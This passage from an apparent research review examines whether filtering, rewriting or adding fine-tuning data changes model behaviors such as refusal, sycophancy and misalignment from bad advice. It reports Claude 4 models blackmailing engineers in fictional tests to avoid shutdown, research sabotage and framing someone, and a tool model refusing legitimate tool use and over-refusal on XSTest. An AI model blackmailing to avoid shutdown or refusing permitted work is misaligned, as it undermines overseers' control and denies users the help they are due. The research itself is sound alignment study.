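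|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| True source labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe work when half the data is harmful and comes from one distinctive source. Finding a few dozen relevant examples among 25,000 is much harder, so this control doesn't show that the methods could have found them.

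Filtering with the influence function left fewer harmful examples in the data than filtering with the activation comparison, but the resulting model gave about twice as many misaligned answers. The effect of filtering may therefore depend on which harmful examples are removed as well as how many.

### Unequal influence among harmful examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this directly with 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on the examples, ranked them with an influence function, and retrained without a fifth of them. They trained each version with 12 seeds.

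| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Removing the least influential examples of bad advice made the model worse, apparently because they had been diluting the others. They were still harmful, since training on them alone also produced a misaligned model.

Removing the most influential fifth of the data reduced misalignment only slightly because the remaining examples were more than enough to cause it. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. A method can therefore correctly identify the most influential examples even if deleting them changes little. Consistent with this, Kowal and colleagues found that the most influential examples alone could make a model more malicious than the full dataset did.

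It is hard to tell which examples matter most by reading them. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, identified them less well than the influence function did. Advice that was clearly wrong or overconfident tended to have more influence, but only moderately. The ranking also depends on the model, so a developer who uses another model's influence scores may remove the wrong examples. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75–0.85 between rankings from different seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3–0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice.

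### An existing character or a cause spread over all the data?

Rosser and Lee think the most likely explanation for their results is that SFT brings out an assistant character the model had already learned. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes reasoning traces, instruction-like text and Tülu 3's data, from which Ai2 built much of the later SFT mixture. Deleting an example from the SFT data may therefore leave similar examples in the mid-training data. If the model has learned that a typical assistant presents both sides and validates feelings, training it to act as an assistant on coding problems could bring out those habits too.

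The mid-trained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the shortened SFT. Some behaviors may therefore have seemed rare before SFT only because the model often strayed from the question. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only usable answers, its behavior became more like that of the SFT model. The difference disappeared for some behaviors but remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the three that were weaker after training on code alone.

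They also cut off the released Olmo 3 Think SFT model's answers just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviors, but it didn't refuse or validate feelings. SFT seems to have taught those two behaviors, but filtering affected only refusal. A character that existed before SFT therefore doesn't fully explain why the model kept validating feelings after filtering.

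Alternatively, SFT may teach the behaviors through weak signals spread over nearly all the data. For example, coding answers could share a tone or way of reasoning with the conversations and so teach some of the same habits. Removing 10% or 25% of the examples would then leave most of the signal.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, trained a teacher model to prefer a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal. Removing the sequences with the highest attribution scores reduced the preference in some cases, but scores for whole sequences were of little use on Olmo 3 7B.

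Ignoring individual tokens during training worked better. The preference depended heavily on about 10% of the tokens, those where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. A signal can therefore appear in most examples but depend on only a few tokens in each. Rosser and Lee removed whole examples, so their results can't rule out such a signal.

Two changes to the code-only experiment would help separate the explanations:

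| Change | If SFT brings out an existing character | If the signal is spread over the data |
|---|---|---|
| A model without the behavior writes the coding answers | the behavior still appears | the behavior weakens or disappears |
| Training starts from a model that has never seen assistant-like text | the behavior does not appear | the behavior still appears |

Rosser and Lee came close to running the second test by starting from the model before mid-training. After four times as much training, the model acted as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviors. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, and narrow training reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both results suggest that mid-training was part of the cause. But pretraining data can also contain chatbot conversations, and models that showed less of a behavior were often worse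 assistants in general. Nobody has yet reported running the first test for these behaviors.

Earlier training may also matter in models other than Olmo. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from reinforcement learning. That finding doesn't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

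### Why did filtering work on OLMo 2?

Xiao and Aranguri's successful intervention on OLMo 2 seems to conflict with these results, but the two studies differed in several ways:

| | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | DPO | SFT |
| Behavior | complying with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction | seven behaviors, mostly general habits |
| Present before that stage? | no | apparently yes, for most |
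| Training data | 378,000 pairs | about 25,000 examples |
| Share removed | 8% | 10% or 25% |
| Result | 63% fewer harmful answers | mostly no better than random removal, except for refusal |

The choice of attribution method probably doesn't explain the different results. Both studies used activations, gradients and a judge model, and Rosser and Lee based their activation method on the earlier work. The training stage can't fully explain them either, because Murray and colleagues weakened Tülu 3's tendency to deny true claims by removing a small group of SFT examples.

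The nature of the behavior is a more likely explanation. The OLMo 2 fault was narrow, first appeared during DPO, and was explicitly rewarded in many preference pairs. Most of the Olmo 3 behaviors were broad and seem to have existed before SFT. Both studies also found that filtering changed how often the model refused.

Scale could also matter. A small LoRA trained on 25,000 examples may mainly bring out behaviors the model already had, while full SFT on far more data could teach new ones that filtering can remove. Researchers could test this by repeating the Olmo 3 experiment at full size, or by trying to remove a narrow SFT behavior in the smaller setup.

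Filtering also changed refusals in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). After SFT on a mixture that included public data, a 4-billion-parameter model failed to use a tool on 374 of 400 simple requests that required one. The base model had used a tool on all 400. Many of the public examples contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools". After the researchers removed these examples, the model used a tool on all 400 requests again. But of the 240 requests for which no tool was suitable, it used a tool on 33 more than the base model had. The filter had removed examples of justified refusals along with unjustified ones.

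### Rewriting answers instead of deleting them

Rewriting an example's answer can have a much larger effect than deleting the example. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an influence function to select 2.5% of an SFT dataset, then changed those examples in different ways. Their main tests measured how often four models abstained, meaning they declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers consistently made the models abstain more or less often, depending on what the new answers taught.

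They found the same pattern for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. These results are for the examples that the influence function ranked as most helpful for refusal (higher scores are better):

| Change to the selected examples | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 84.1 | 51.6 |
| Delete them | 78.4 | 82.5 | 47.2 |
| Double their weight | 77.9 | 81.6 | 53.6 |
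| Rewrite the answers to encourage refusal | 88.0 | 85.9 | 25.2 |
| Rewrite the answers to discourage refusal | 33.4 | 41.6 | 25.2 |

Rewriting a random 2.5% of the examples to encourage refusal left the WildJailbreak score almost unchanged, at 79.5, so the examples selected with the influence function were more useful to rewrite than random ones. For discouraging refusal, the benefit of selecting examples this way depended on the test. Random rewriting lowered the WildJailbreak score to 34.6, almost as far as rewriting the selected examples did, but lowered the HarmBench score only to 63.1.

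The XSTest score fell after refusal training, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. The evidence is mixed, because the score on WildJailbreak's harmless requests rose from 64.4 to 76.4.

The weak effect of deletion here doesn't necessarily contradict Rosser and Lee's success with refusal. Luo and colleagues removed a much smaller share of the data and ranked the data with an influence function, which was the least effective method in the financial-advice control.

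As with swapping labels, a successful rewrite doesn't show that the original examples caused the behavior, because training on the new answers may cause most of the change.

### Curating for general quality

Some researchers filter a mixture for overall quality instead of targeting a particular behavior. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) combined parts of Tülu 3's SFT mixture with parts of SmolTalk, a mixture that has more multi-turn conversations. A judge model rated the prompts, and the researchers selected examples with good prompts and highly rated answers. They then relaxed the thresholds slightly to restore tasks that the filter had made too rare. The result, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3's mixture.

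| SFT mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| TuluTalk | 51.62 | 35.89 |

The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks. On Llama, TuluTalk's lead of 1.3 points over Tülu 3 is about twice the smallest difference reliably detectable from one pair of Tülu 3's 8B runs. Its lead of 0.24 over SmolTalk is well within the noise. In an earlier trial with about a tenth of the data, TuluTalk scored slightly lower than SmolTalk on both models. The results support using TuluTalk as a smaller replacement for either mixture, but not the claim that it is better than SmolTalk.

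*When Data is the Algorithm* uses a similar approach for preference data. Its mixture, UltraMix, draws 190,000 pairs from the study's five preference datasets and is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's preference data, which the study calls TuluDPO. DPO on UltraMix gave a higher average score than DPO on TuluDPO for all eight starting models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The seed spread for these DPO runs is unknown, but noise alone would rarely produce gains on all eight. Because the researchers used the Llama and Qwen results to refine the mixture, the gains of 1.1 to 1.9 points on the other six models are better evidence.

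Most of the improvement came from pairs that the researchers had removed and then put back. Their first version kept 170,000 pairs that had good prompts and a chosen answer that a reward model scored higher than the rejected one. Compared with TuluDPO, it changed the averages by between −0.5 and +0.9 points, with a gain of only 0.2 on Llama. Restoring 17,000 math and coding pairs raised Llama's average by another 1.2 points, and restoring 3,000 pairs for instruction following and reasoning raised it by 0.7.

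UltraMix contains pairs from four datasets besides TuluDPO, so its advantage doesn't show that the discarded TuluDPO pairs were harmful. Training on TuluDPO with only those pairs removed would test that. The 14 benchmarks also don't measure sycophancy, answer length or refusal of harmful requests, so a mixture with a better average could be worse on any of these.

### Adding data instead of removing it

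Sometimes a behavior comes from a gap in the training data, so there is nothing to remove. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to such a gap. Most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat and did not cover situations where a model acts on its own using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore fell back on what they learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AI.

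In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behavior to one character, and it fits Rosser and Lee's view that many behaviors can be linked to the same character.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried adding different kinds of data to Sonnet 4's training. The rates are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

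| Added data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on good behavior alone helped surprisingly little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. Training on answers that explained the reasons worked much better. The advice data was the most efficient, although in it the user faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. The model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Training on data that resembles a test can therefore improve the score without fixing the wider problem.

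The wording of the advice mattered as much as its subject. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

Another approach adds training data about AI before the model is trained to chat. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, then applied ordinary SFT. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

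These experiments show that adding data can fix a fault without anyone identifying a harmful source. Some of the existing data may still have contributed to the fault, but testing that would require a removal experiment.

The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used environments designed to make the model less harmful, so it was a weaker test than long training on unrelated tasks such as coding. In a later project that used automated researchers to develop fixes for ten alignment failures, Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
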